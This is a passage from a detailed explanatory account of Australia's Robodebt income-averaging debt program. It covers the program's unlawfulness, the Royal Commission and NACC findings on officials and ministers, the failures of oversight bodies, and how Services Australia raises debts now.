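The last condition leaves room for averaging in some cases. For example, if an employer confirmed that someone worked the same hours for the same pay all year, dividing the total by 26 could be a reasonable way to find their fortnightly wages. The declaration is still in force, because Beach set aside only the orders approving the first settlement. But the government had agreed to the declaration too, so neither Amato's case nor the class action produced a contested ruling on averaging.

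The Royal Commission found that averaging, as DHS had proposed to use it, was "in fact inconsistent with social security legislation", as quoted in LSJ. DSS lawyers had raised the same concern in 2014 (p. xxv), and tribunal members had rejected averaged debts while the program was running. A royal commission cannot make a binding ruling on the law, but the Commission's finding agrees with what the government had already admitted in court. A Services Australia staff instruction published by Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website, also states that it is unlawful to calculate employment income debts solely from averaged ATO data.

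### When a computer's output counts as a decision

People can ask an internal review officer, and then a tribunal, to change a decision about their benefits. If a computer produced the result, the government might argue that nobody had made a decision for them to challenge.

That problem arose in tax law in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer relied on a computer-generated ATO letter that appeared to let him settle his tax debt without paying further interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to reflect how technology had changed the way agencies make decisions.

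Section 6A largely avoids this problem in social security law. It treats a computer program's decision as the secretary's, so people have a decision to challenge even if no officer considered their case. This protected recipients as well as helping DHS automate its work.

Not every computer output counts as a decision. After *Hangan*, raising a debt clearly does. An initiation letter probably does not, because it only asked for information. Someone who thought the data match was wrong could tell DHS, but probably had no decision to challenge in a tribunal until DHS raised a debt.

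People could appeal averaged debts even though the debts were invalid. In *Collector of Customs (NSW) v Brian Lawlor Automotive* (1979), the Federal Court held that a tribunal can review a decision even if the official had no legal power to make it. Otherwise, people would have no right to a review of the government's most serious errors.

Lawyers can still debate whether a program can be "satisfied" of a fact, as the law requires of a decision-maker. The answer would have made little practical difference for the OCI, because DHS had not programmed it to check for evidence of steady wages before averaging them. DHS's later instructions did not require compliance officers to check for it either.

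## Who approved the program and who knew of the legal problem

In December 2014 a DSS lawyer advised colleagues that debts based on averaged income might not comply with social security law. On 25 March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the program based on a written submission that did not mention averaging or any need for new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) used officials' emails to trace much of what happened between those dates.

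Kathryn Campbell headed DHS and Finn Pratt headed DSS. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, was directly responsible for DHS. Scott Morrison, as Minister for Social Services, was responsible for the whole portfolio and took its proposals to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which could approve the spending. None of them could change the fortnightly income test, because only Parliament can amend the Act.

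### The idea inside DHS

Early in 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in DHS's compliance branch, asked his team how they could review more cases with less checking. In an April email he wondered why DHS needed further verification before using data from a trusted source such as the ATO. He recognised that using the data without it would mean making assumptions about "smoothing" income, DHS's word for averaging. In June he wrote a minute arguing that the Act already allowed averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it. His manager, Scott Britton, approved the minute.

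DHS lawyers had little part in this. One of them, John Barnett, raised concerns in July about the accuracy of any debt amounts DHS quoted to people. His division suggested that letters refer to a "possible debt" and leave out the figure. Ryman replied that this seemed to defeat the purpose.

The branch also had a planning document from December 2014, based on the program's first group of cases, that put the increase in debts from averaging at 13.06 per cent. DHS later told Glenn that it had not modelled errors in either direction. That may have been literally true, since the 13 per cent is an overall effect and not a count of errors, but DHS did know that averaging tended to raise the total.

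That month the branch drafted its first Cabinet submission. In the attached checklist, staff indicated that the legal risk had been assessed and that the proposal needed no legislation. The NACC found no evidence that they had consulted a DHS lawyer about either answer.

### What DSS advised in 2014

DHS and DSS officials discussed the idea in October 2014. One DSS official who attended meetings that month later told the NACC that the idea had seemed laughable, and another said it was bad enough to make him want to swear. Neither told DHS this at the time, and DHS kept working on the idea.

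On 7 November David Mason, a DSS policy official, wrote that the method did not accord with the legislation and could produce the wrong debt. He could not see how anyone would defend such a debt in a tribunal or court, particularly when DHS had the power to get wage records from employers. Five days later Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, told colleagues that DSS would take the proposal "off the table" once the lawyers confirmed this.

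Simon Jordan, a DSS lawyer, provided the legal advice on 18 December. It was short and more cautious than Mason's. Jordan wrote that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS officials read this together with the policy advice and reached the firmer conclusion that averaging was unlawful without new legislation, which later accounts often wrongly attribute to the legal advice itself. By then the Christmas break had begun, and nobody at DSS told DHS about the advice until January.

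### The warning in the minister's brief

Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later Campbell briefed him on DHS's work, and he asked for options to strengthen the integrity of welfare payments, especially against fraud. He said in an interview in January that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS put its averaging proposal first on the list of options, with estimated savings of $1.2 billion.

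In the draft brief of 15 January 2015, DHS described averaging openly and acknowledged that the proposal would need a change to policy and possibly to legislation. The next day Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager at DSS, told his superior, Serena Wilson, that the law would not support debts calculated this way. Wilson, the deputy secretary responsible for social security, replied that she would raise it with DHS and tell Pratt. On 20 January DSS told DHS in writing that neither current policy nor legislation supported the proposal.

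Ryman drafted a response and asked his staff whether they had "any exposure". One colleague thought they had none, but another, Michelle Poel, wanted to ask DHS's lawyers whether anything prevented the department from averaging income as it proposed. Ryman told her to hold off because he believed they were "very safe" on the policy advice they already had. DHS's lawyers had advised him on 14 January about other parts of the online process, but not about whether averaging was lawful.

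In a phone call on 22 January, Whitecross told Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of compliance, that DHS would still have to collect evidence of when people had earned their money. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this but said that DHS lacked the staff to collect the evidence and would not achieve the $1.2 billion if it left out the doubtful cases. Whitecross ended the call expecting to hear no more of the proposal.

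About three hours later, Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new description of the proposal that no longer mentioned averaging or the need for legislation. DSS officials then put a warning about legislation back in. Golightly objected to its strong wording and asked why they could not simply say that the proposal needed legislative change. Whitecross shortened the comments.

Morrison therefore received the warning in a single sentence of the 12 February brief. *Justice for Robodebt*, James Cook University's slides on the Royal Commission's findings, quotes the brief as stating that DSS had advised that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". On 20 February Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the proposal and, according to the Royal Commission, agreed that they would prepare a package of policy and legislative changes for him.

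### The Cabinet submission

No such package followed. On 27 February Withnell told Kimber and another DSS manager, Paul McBride, that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. The NACC found that Withnell knew this was untrue. He deleted the references to averaging from the draft submission and added a statement that the program would not change how the government assessed income.

Kimber and McBride were deceived only briefly. The NACC concluded that by 25 March they knew the program would use averaging, but had come to accept an argument that Ryman and Britton sincerely believed. DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, so on this view the new program changed nothing in principle and needed no new law. The argument did not account for the fact that officers used to look for a person's actual wages before averaging.

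According to the NACC, Wilson seems to have been the only DSS official involved who still thought in March that DHS had dropped averaging. The three DSS officials therefore had two incompatible reasons for withdrawing the same objection.

| Date | Step | Who took it | What they knew about averaging and the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Approved the concept within DHS | Scott Britton | Ryman's view that the Act already allowed averaging |
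| 20 February 2015 | Authorised further development | Scott Morrison | DSS's advice that the proposal needed legislative change |
| March 2015 | Signed the submission for DSS | Finn Pratt | Probably Wilson's concerns from January |
| 25 March 2015 | Approved the budget measure | Expenditure Review Committee | A submission that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed |

The committee dealt with the measure as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. The Department of Finance and other central agencies had already examined it. In the NACC's view, Finance must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, because nothing else in the proposal could have produced them. This inference is reasonable, but only about what some officials understood. Ministers on the committee mostly worked from Finance's summaries.

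The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changing the budget rules so that every new policy proposal states whether it needs legislation to be lawful, includes any legal advice on the question, and states whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm, has reviewed and agreed with that advice (recommendations 15.1 to 15.3). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in February 2026 that these changes were in place. The NACC thought competent independent advice would very probably have stopped the program in 2015, at least until Parliament changed the law.

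### What the Royal Commission found about ministers

The Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" (p. 106). He knew that the proposal relied on averaging and that DSS had said it needed legislation, but a few weeks later he took to Cabinet a submission giving the opposite legal position, without asking why the advice had changed. Morrison "rejected completely" the findings (The New Daily, *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception*, 2023). In his *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, he argued that he had told the departments to resolve the outstanding legal issues and that their final submission explicitly advised him that legislation was unnecessary.

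The other three ministers whom the Commission criticised most heavily took office after Cabinet had approved the program. The Commission criticised them for what they did once there were reasons to doubt the program.

Christian Porter succeeded Morrison as Minister for Social Services in September 2015 and held the post during the public controversy of early 2017. The Commission found that he had no rational basis for being satisfied that the program was lawful. He had relied on his general knowledge of how Cabinet submissions work, without knowing what this one contained or whether it mentioned averaging. Porter testified that he had assumed the approval process would have dealt with any legal problem. Morrison, who had taken the submission through that process, said that he had relied on the departments.

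Alan Tudge was Minister for Human Services when DHS launched the OCI. The Commission found that he had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the program, and that he had failed to have the program's basic features reviewed. Tudge rejected the finding that he had abused his power. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* reports that he also said his lawyers could see no basis for a successful civil or criminal case against him.

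Stuart Robert was briefly in charge of DHS in 2015–16 and became responsible for the agency again in May 2019. The Commission found that he had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with figures he knew could not be right (p. 302). Shorten cited this passage when the report came out. Robert had told the hearings that Cabinet solidarity required him to defend government policy whatever his private doubts. The Commission answered that Cabinet solidarity does not require a minister to make false statements of fact. After the report, according to RealKM, Robert described himself as the minister who had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the program.

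### Campbell, Leon and the Public Service Commission

The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet submission was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that she did nothing of substance when she later received information suggesting that averaging was unlawful. Campbell accepted in evidence that the submission could mislead Cabinet, but said she had overlooked the missing information and had not intended to deceive anyone. The Commission did not believe that such an experienced official had made that mistake.

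The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) then examined whether 16 public servants had breached their code of conduct (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*). In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had breached the code a total of 97 times. It named only the two former heads of DHS, Campbell (12 breaches) and Renée Leon (13 breaches), who succeeded Campbell in 2017.

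Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice or respond adequately to public criticism and staff complaints, and allowing a culture in which people could not properly examine the program. Leon's breaches included misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman and taking too long to tell the responsible minister about legal doubts. Leon responded that she had sought authoritative legal advice and acted to end averaging once she had it. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, gave that advice in September 2019.

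A breach is a finding that particular conduct broke a particular part of the code, so one episode can produce several breaches. Leon's higher total therefore does not mean she was more responsible than Campbell for the program. She joined DHS more than two years after Cabinet approved the measure.

Current employees faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the APSC could do little to former employees beyond making a finding against them. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the Public Service Act to make clear that the APSC's head could inquire into former agency heads (recommendation 23.7).

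### The sealed chapter

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a separate chapter and asked the government to keep it sealed so that publication would not prejudice later court cases. The public learned in July 2023 that she had referred people for investigation, but not who they were. The NACC named the six people referred to it and summarised the findings against them on 11 March 2026. Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek announced in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government would table the chapter now that the investigations had finished.

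The government then released the chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* lists referrals to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a legal professional body, the heads of departments and the Australian Public Service Commission. The chapter contains more serious allegations than the volumes published earlier, because it deals with dishonesty as well as failures of duty.

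| Person | Sealed chapter | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS | Helped write the submission, knowing that it left out averaging and the legal problem | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging to Leon in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
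| Kathryn Campbell, DHS | Was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, and blocked legal advice and a consultants' report in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known that the submission was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The allegation against Morrison is more tentative than some reports suggest. Canberra Daily writes that Holmes referred him for "knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled", but in the passage the NACC quotes, Holmes wrote that the evidence raised the question of whether he knew, or dishonestly refrained from finding out.

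### How the NACC reached its findings

In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) decided to take no action on the referrals. After complaints, the independent inspector who oversees the NACC found that its head, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation, which began on 4 April 2025. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, with Nettle as chief adviser. The NACC's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) confirms that Brereton took no part. Kilgour's team took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, mostly in private hearings over 35 days.

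Kilgour found that Withnell had acted corruptly by lying to Kimber and McBride about averaging. She was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because he might by then have accepted Ryman's view that no legislation was needed. Her finding is narrower than the Royal Commission's, which concerned Cabinet. Withnell admitted to the NACC that he had written the changes that removed mention of averaging and that he had always known the program would use it.

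Wilson's case concerned the Ombudsman's investigation two years later. Kilgour found that she had left the 2014 legal advice out of DSS's first response to a request for documents. In a second response, Wilson gave the impression that DHS had changed its proposal after DSS objected, and that the 2014 advice therefore concerned a different program. Wilson accepted that she had probably omitted the advice. She also testified that DHS had persuaded her in 2015 that it would not use averaging. She later discovered that it did, but she did not tell the Ombudsman and instead supported DHS's claim that the program was lawful.

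Neither case went to prosecutors. The possible offences were dishonestly influencing a public official, which carried up to five years in prison, and giving false or misleading information, which carried up to 12 months. What Withnell and Wilson told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in private hearings helped Kilgour establish what had happened, but the law prevents a criminal court from using it against them. Both offences require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Kilgour thought a jury would have reasonable doubt without their admissions.

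Kilgour cleared Campbell on all three matters. One was an allegation that in 2017 Campbell had told the consulting firm PwC not to deliver a report that DHS had paid it to write about the program. Kilgour decided it was more likely that Golightly had given the instruction. Golightly managed the contract, had tried to influence the review before and feared criticism of her own role. Campbell denied any involvement under oath, and nobody contradicted her. But Golightly had died before the Royal Commission began, so neither inquiry could hear her side.

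The NACC agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and called what had happened serious maladministration, even though it cleared some of those involved of corruption. Campbell could breach the public service code 12 times without acting corruptly, because the code also covers failures of care and diligence.

The NACC also quoted Justice Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in 2021. He found little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the program was unlawful, and thought a massive "stuff-up" was a better explanation than a conspiracy. He wrote that before the Royal Commission released its documents. The findings against Withnell and Wilson show deliberate deception at two important points, but they do not show a common plan.

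### Whether the two commissions disagree about Morrison

Holmes asked whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister under the Cabinet Handbook, which makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they present to Cabinet. Kilgour had to decide whether Morrison had acted dishonestly or in breach of public trust. A minister can fail Holmes's test through carelessness without having done either.

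Their standards of proof explain less of the difference. Royal commissions generally decide whether something is more likely than not. The NACC does too, but it applies the *Briginshaw* rule that serious allegations need stronger evidence. A referral requires much less than either, since Holmes only had to think that the information might raise a corruption issue.

Kilgour's finding on honesty is compatible with Holmes's report, but the two reports conflict on whether Morrison should have known that the submission was misleading. Holmes found that the contradiction required Morrison to ask an obvious question, while Kilgour did not accept that he "should have realised" the submission was misleading.

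Kilgour gave practical reasons. Departments often disagreed about a proposal early on and settled their differences later, and their signatures on the final submission assured ministers that they had done so. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Kilgour also argued that an experienced politician who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because it would soon have come out. This last argument is weak because the omission did not become public for years.

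Holmes and Kilgour also disagreed about what Morrison would have been told if he had asked the question. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had apparently abandoned averaging, which Morrison knew was still the basis of the proposal. Kilgour thought Pratt would have asked Wilson, Wilson would have asked Kimber, and Morrison would have heard that DSS now understood the program better and considered it lawful. Kilgour's version depends on Wilson checking with Kimber first. But Kilgour also found that Wilson still believed DHS had dropped averaging, so Wilson could easily have given the answer Holmes expected.

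The evidence supports Kilgour on whether Morrison was dishonest. No witness told the NACC that Morrison had asked to avoid legislation, and there is no evidence that he suspected a deception. But Holmes has the better argument on whether he should have asked about the missing legislation. Five weeks before the committee met, Morrison had agreed to receive a package of legislative changes, and the submission arrived without the package or an explanation.

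Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claims more than the NACC decided. Holmes had rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials told him DHS had an established practice of averaging when people did not respond. Morrison says the NACC has shown that this evidence "was not untrue". Kilgour found that DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, after officers had looked for other information, but she considered it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told Morrison about the practice before the committee met.

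## Why complaints, tribunals and inquiries did not stop it sooner

By early 2017 staff, recipients, welfare groups and tribunal members had all objected to averaging. The government went on raising debts on averaged income alone until 19 November 2019. The length of the delay depends on which warning one counts from:

| Date | Warning | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2014 | A DSS lawyer advised that averaging might not comply with the law | 4 years 11 months |
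| December 2016 | A national welfare group told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | 2 years 11 months |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2018 | A private law firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | 1 year 3 months |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove a debt in a current court case | 8 months |
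| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | About 2 months |

The 2014 advice was cautious, and DSS received it before Cabinet had approved the program. March 2017 is probably the fairest starting point, because DHS then had a clear ruling from outside the department. DHS raised about 70 per cent of the program's debts after February 2017.

### Staff and recipients

Compliance officers such as Colleen Taylor could see early on what the new method did to individual cases. In November 2019 the staff union said that the government had been ignoring Centrelink staff for years (Easton 2019, *Senate*). Staff could warn their managers but could not make them respond, because managers had no process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended one (recommendation 13.2).

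Recipients got more attention in December 2016 and January 2017, when news outlets and social media carried many stories about wrong debts. People shared their cases under the name #NotMyDebt, and volunteers collected them on a website. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the Minister for Human Services in December 2016, objecting that DHS was averaging income instead of using actual fortnightly figures, and was charging penalties without establishing that it had reached the person.

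Holmes wrote in her overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times, that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the program at that point. Instead, ministers attacked the critics in the media and insisted that the system had not changed.

DHS had also made it harder for people to object. Drawing on "behavioural insights", its staff left the compliance phone number out of the first letters so that people would have to respond online. The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about OCI debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. By 27 January, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people under the OCI, which is about 300 people for every complaint.

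### Internal reviews and the tribunal

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the Royal Commission that averaging could give inaccurate figures. But some people in the department believed they could rely on tax data when they could not contact an employer (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023). A reviewer who shared that belief might correct a debt if the person found payslips, but had little reason to question averaging itself. Bundy also admitted she had never read a major 2017 tribunal ruling against the debts (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

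Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) often rejected averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because DHS had averaged the person's income. It also counted 114 in which the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant legislation and legal principles. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten gave Parliament a slightly lower figure of 424 cases against averaging. On either count, the tribunal rejected averaging in about four out of five of these cases.

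Terry Carney made one of these decisions on 8 March 2017, a year before he published his article on the burden of proof. He concluded that DHS was acting unlawfully by using automated averaging to raise debts. He heard the case in the tribunal's first tier, which sat in private and did not publish its decisions. DHS did not appeal or change its method. In such cases, it obtained other evidence of that one person's earnings, as the tribunal directed, and continued averaging other people's income.

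Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. In September, the month of his fifth ruling, Cabinet rejected his bid for another term, as ABC News (2023) reported. He had served for almost 40 years. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the government had let him go to prevent scrutiny.

An appeal would have taken a case to the second tier, where the decision would have become public. Either side could then have asked the Federal Court to rule on the law. Recipients who won in the first tier had no reason to appeal, so the government decided whether their cases went further.

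DHS had agreed to refer decisions to DSS if they involved a significant error of law or an important policy issue. The two departments' joint litigation principles also required them to consider whether an appeal would clarify a significant legal point. Section 8(f) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required the secretary of DSS to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Holmes concluded that because DHS thought the rulings were wrong, it should have referred them for a possible appeal and should not have ignored them and continued averaging.

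If DHS had stopped raising averaged debts in March 2017, when Carney first ruled against them, it could have spared as many as 330,000 of the about 433,000 people who eventually had such debts. Carney told ABC News that the program might have affected only a few hundred people if DHS had acted on his decisions. That figure is far too low, because DHS had raised averaged debts against more than 99,000 people before his first ruling.

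In mid-2018 another tribunal member relied on Carney's article to rule that averaging was unlawful, and this time DHS did refer the decision to DSS. DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft that arrived in August, the firm wrote that the law did not allow the government to work out a person's entitlement by averaging employer-reported income. Holmes thought DSS should at least have consulted the Solicitor-General immediately. DSS did not act on the draft or have it finalised.

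### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 recommendations would have made the program fairer to use, but they left averaging in place. Richard Glenn's office began investigating in January 2017, and he released his report on 10 April, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017). DHS accepted all eight of his recommendations. Glenn asked DHS to review some of the recovery fees it had charged, warn people that it might average their income, and help those who could not get evidence. He also asked it to treat more people as vulnerable and to evaluate the OCI before expanding it.

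On 19 February his staff asked DSS what legal authority DHS had for averaging, and requested any legal advice on the subject. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) traced what happened next through officials' emails. DSS had Simon Jordan's advice from 2014 and another from Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer, dated 24 January 2017. Pulford had written, in a few lines, that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. She cited no legislation or case. She later recalled a policy official telling her that the department needed a legal justification for the practice.

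Pulford told colleagues that the Ombudsman's request covered the 2014 advice too, and her branch head agreed, but DSS sent only the 2017 advice. The Ombudsman's staff asked again the next day because they had noticed the sentence about legislative change in Morrison's February 2015 brief. They received the 2014 advice only after this second request, along with Serena Wilson's misleading explanation of it.

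Meanwhile DHS was working on the text of the report, having received an outline from Glenn's office on 30 January. Michael Robinson, a DHS official, told colleagues that they had an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and could paste in the department's wording. Another official, Jonathan Hutson, wanted to go beyond correcting facts and "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Agencies normally correct errors in a draft, and both Hutson and Malisa Golightly believed that the outline relied on inaccurate press reports.

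Glenn's office drafted a passage on whether averaging was legal, but he left it out. An ombudsman cannot make a binding ruling on the law, and DSS had assured him that the system met legal requirements. That may explain why he did not declare averaging unlawful, but it is a weaker excuse for writing that the OCI's rules accurately captured "the legislative and policy requirements".

The Ombudsman Act also gave him the power to refer questions to the AAT or recommend that an agency do so. The Royal Commission found that Glenn had taken none of the available steps to resolve the question, and that he could have published the draft passage anyway, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The Commission concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good" because supporters of the program used the report to deflect criticism.

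The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018. DHS replied that averaged data was the best evidence available when people had not supplied their own, and persuaded the office not to mention legality in its follow-up report. In March 2019, the government's lawyers told DHS that averaging could not prove a debt. When the report came out in April, the new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, welcomed "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

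### The PwC report

In February 2017 DHS hired the consulting firm PwC, for $853,859 excluding tax, to review its compliance work. The contract required a report at the end of the project, which DHS expected to take about eight weeks. PwC's proposal included asking what legal basis DHS had for its rules, but according to the NACC, the firm's task did not include checking whether averaged debts were accurate.

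DHS soon wanted help with its budget. In March a PwC partner told a colleague that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding". PwC worked with DHS staff on new criteria for selecting people who were more likely to have a debt.

A PwC employee circulated a draft of the final report on 10 April, the same day Glenn published his. Holmes found that PwC had substantially completed the report by about June, when someone at DHS told the firm not to deliver it. DHS paid the rest of the fee anyway. When the NACC asked PwC for any record of the instruction, the firm produced eight documents, but none mentioned it.

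Jason McNamara, the DHS manager who set the scope of PwC's work, testified that he was buying "arms, legs and brains" and was not interested in documents. That could be an innocent reason for doing without a report, but it is an odd one because the contract required a report and PwC had almost finished it. Holmes described the report as critical of the program. It might still not have stopped averaging, because PwC had not been hired to test whether the debts were right.

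### The Senate inquiries

The Senate began its first inquiry on 8 February 2017, according to Parliament of Australia. Many people asked the committee to withhold their names or keep their submissions confidential. Its chair, the Greens senator Rachel Siewert, told Pro Bono Australia (2017) that this showed people felt intimidated about speaking out. They had some reason to feel this way, because Alan Tudge used recipients' information in the media.

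The committee's 2017 report criticised the program, but a Senate committee can only make recommendations. Ministers cited Glenn's report in reply. The Senate's later inquiry produced its final report, *Accountability and justice*, in May 2022, two and a half years after the government changed course.

Senators were more effective at making information public. In late November 2019 the Senate passed a motion calling on the government to release its legal advice, Easton reported. In February 2020 a committee obtained an email that the ATO's general counsel had sent on 19 November 2019. He wrote that DSS had received advice that debts based solely on averaging were "not lawful debts", according to The New Daily (2020).

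### The court cases and the November 2019 stop

Recipients could have challenged income averaging in the Federal Court earlier, but hiring a lawyer could easily cost more than the debt. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, made it possible for Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato to sue.

In March 2019 lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor advised DHS that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, because her income had not been steady and no law allowed DHS to treat it as if it were. They rated her chance of winning as "very good", as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports. DHS could either defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt from other evidence in the hope of ending the case. It recalculated the debt as zero. As in the tribunal cases, this removed one person's debt without stopping DHS from using averaging.

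But the same lawyers had suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, and DHS agreed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. DHS would have to show that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the dates the employer had given the ATO (p. xxix). That advice led the government to settle Amato's case.

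On 19 November, eight days before the court made its orders, Stuart Robert announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. This was eight months after the advice about Masterton. At its average rate of about 3,900 debts a week, DHS would have raised about 135,000 debts in that time, though not all by averaging.

DHS played down the change, calling the new policy a "refinement" that applied to a "small cohort" of people who had not responded at all, according to The Canberra Times' *Government received legal advice before robodebt backflip*. The government announced refunds only after the Solicitor-General advised it in May 2020 that it was bound to lose the class action's claim for the money collected.

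## How Services Australia finds and raises debts now

Services Australia still compares the wages people report with the wages their employers report, and people still have to repay real overpayments. Since November 2019, the government's policy has been not to raise debts based on averaged ATO income alone. The agency also has less reason to estimate people's wages, because employers now report them every payday.

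### Reporting wages when the employer pays them

Before 7 December 2020, recipients had to report what they had earned in a fortnight, even if their employer had not yet paid them. A casual worker had to add up their hours and multiply them by the right hourly rates before seeing a payslip. Since then, recipients have reported wages in the fortnight their employer pays them, so they can usually copy the figure from a payslip.

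Employers send wage data to the ATO through the Single Touch Payroll system each time they pay their staff. By November 2023 most employers were using it, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Services Australia could use the data to fill in recipients' income reports in advance, leaving them to check their income rather than calculate it.

People now report income when they are paid, so their reports cover the same fortnight as their employer's payroll records. Suppose someone works $300 worth of shifts at the end of one fortnight and is paid in the next. Under the old rule, they had to report the $300 in the first fortnight, while the employer's records showed the payment in the second. The two appeared inconsistent even though both were correct. Now both show the $300 in the second fortnight.

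Mistakes should also be found sooner. If the pre-filled figure is wrong, the person can check it against a payslip from the same fortnight, whereas under the OCI, people had to look for payslips up to six years old. If Services Australia has the amount and date of each payment, it doesn't need to work them out from a yearly total.

Payroll data cannot prevent every debt. Some employers were still outside the system in 2023. An employer can send a wrong figure, and the recipient may accept it without checking. Debts can also arise for reasons other than wages, such as a change in a partner's income. The new reporting rule doesn't apply to wages from before 7 December 2020, which Services Australia still has to reconstruct when it reviews an old debt.

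### From a possible overpayment to a debt notice

Services Australia and the ATO still exchange data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government get legal advice on the whole exchange and document every step of it (recommendations 16.1 and 16.2). In response, the two agencies committed to reviewing their arrangements against guidance from the privacy and data regulators.

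The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* requires the secretary of DSS to waive a debt of less than $250. If Services Australia records a possible overpayment below that amount, the secretary must give up the right to raise a debt. These rules began on 20 March 2026, and the threshold has been subject to indexation each July since. Deanna Amato's $1.48 overpayment would fall well below the threshold, but the average debt in the 2015 pilots was about ten times as large as the threshold.

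Gallagher and Plibersek (2025), the ministers for government services and social services, promised in *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system* that the waiver would not cover fraud. The Act's main waiver rule has no exception for fraud, but according to a note to the rule, waiving a debt does not stop the secretary from taking other action against a person suspected of fraud.

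For larger amounts, Services Australia needs evidence, such as payslips or payroll records, that connects wages to particular fortnights. It instructs staff not to rely on averaged ATO data alone.

Section 6A of the Administration Act still lets the secretary use computer programs to make decisions, so the law does not require an officer to approve every debt. The main legal protection against another OCI is therefore the need for evidence, which applies to both officers and programs. The 2025 Act adds a power to use programs to waive small debts under the Student Assistance Act. This is a much safer use of automation because wrongly waiving a debt costs the government less than $250, while an OCI error could cost a recipient thousands.

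Debt notices include information about reviews. People can ask Services Australia to explain a debt or apply for a formal review. They can also request an appointment with a social worker, who may refer them to a financial counsellor.

The 2025 Act also gives the secretary more scope to waive larger debts in special circumstances. A false statement that someone else made without the debtor's knowledge no longer rules out this waiver. This could help a person whose partner gave Centrelink false information about their income.

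Gallagher and Plibersek expected the $250 threshold to remove about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, including some that Services Australia had not yet raised. They described this as almost half of the backlog, which would put the total at roughly 2.5 million. The 1.2 million debts are each below $250, so together they are worth less than $300 million. These figures cover accumulated small debts, so they do not show how many debts the agency raises in a year.

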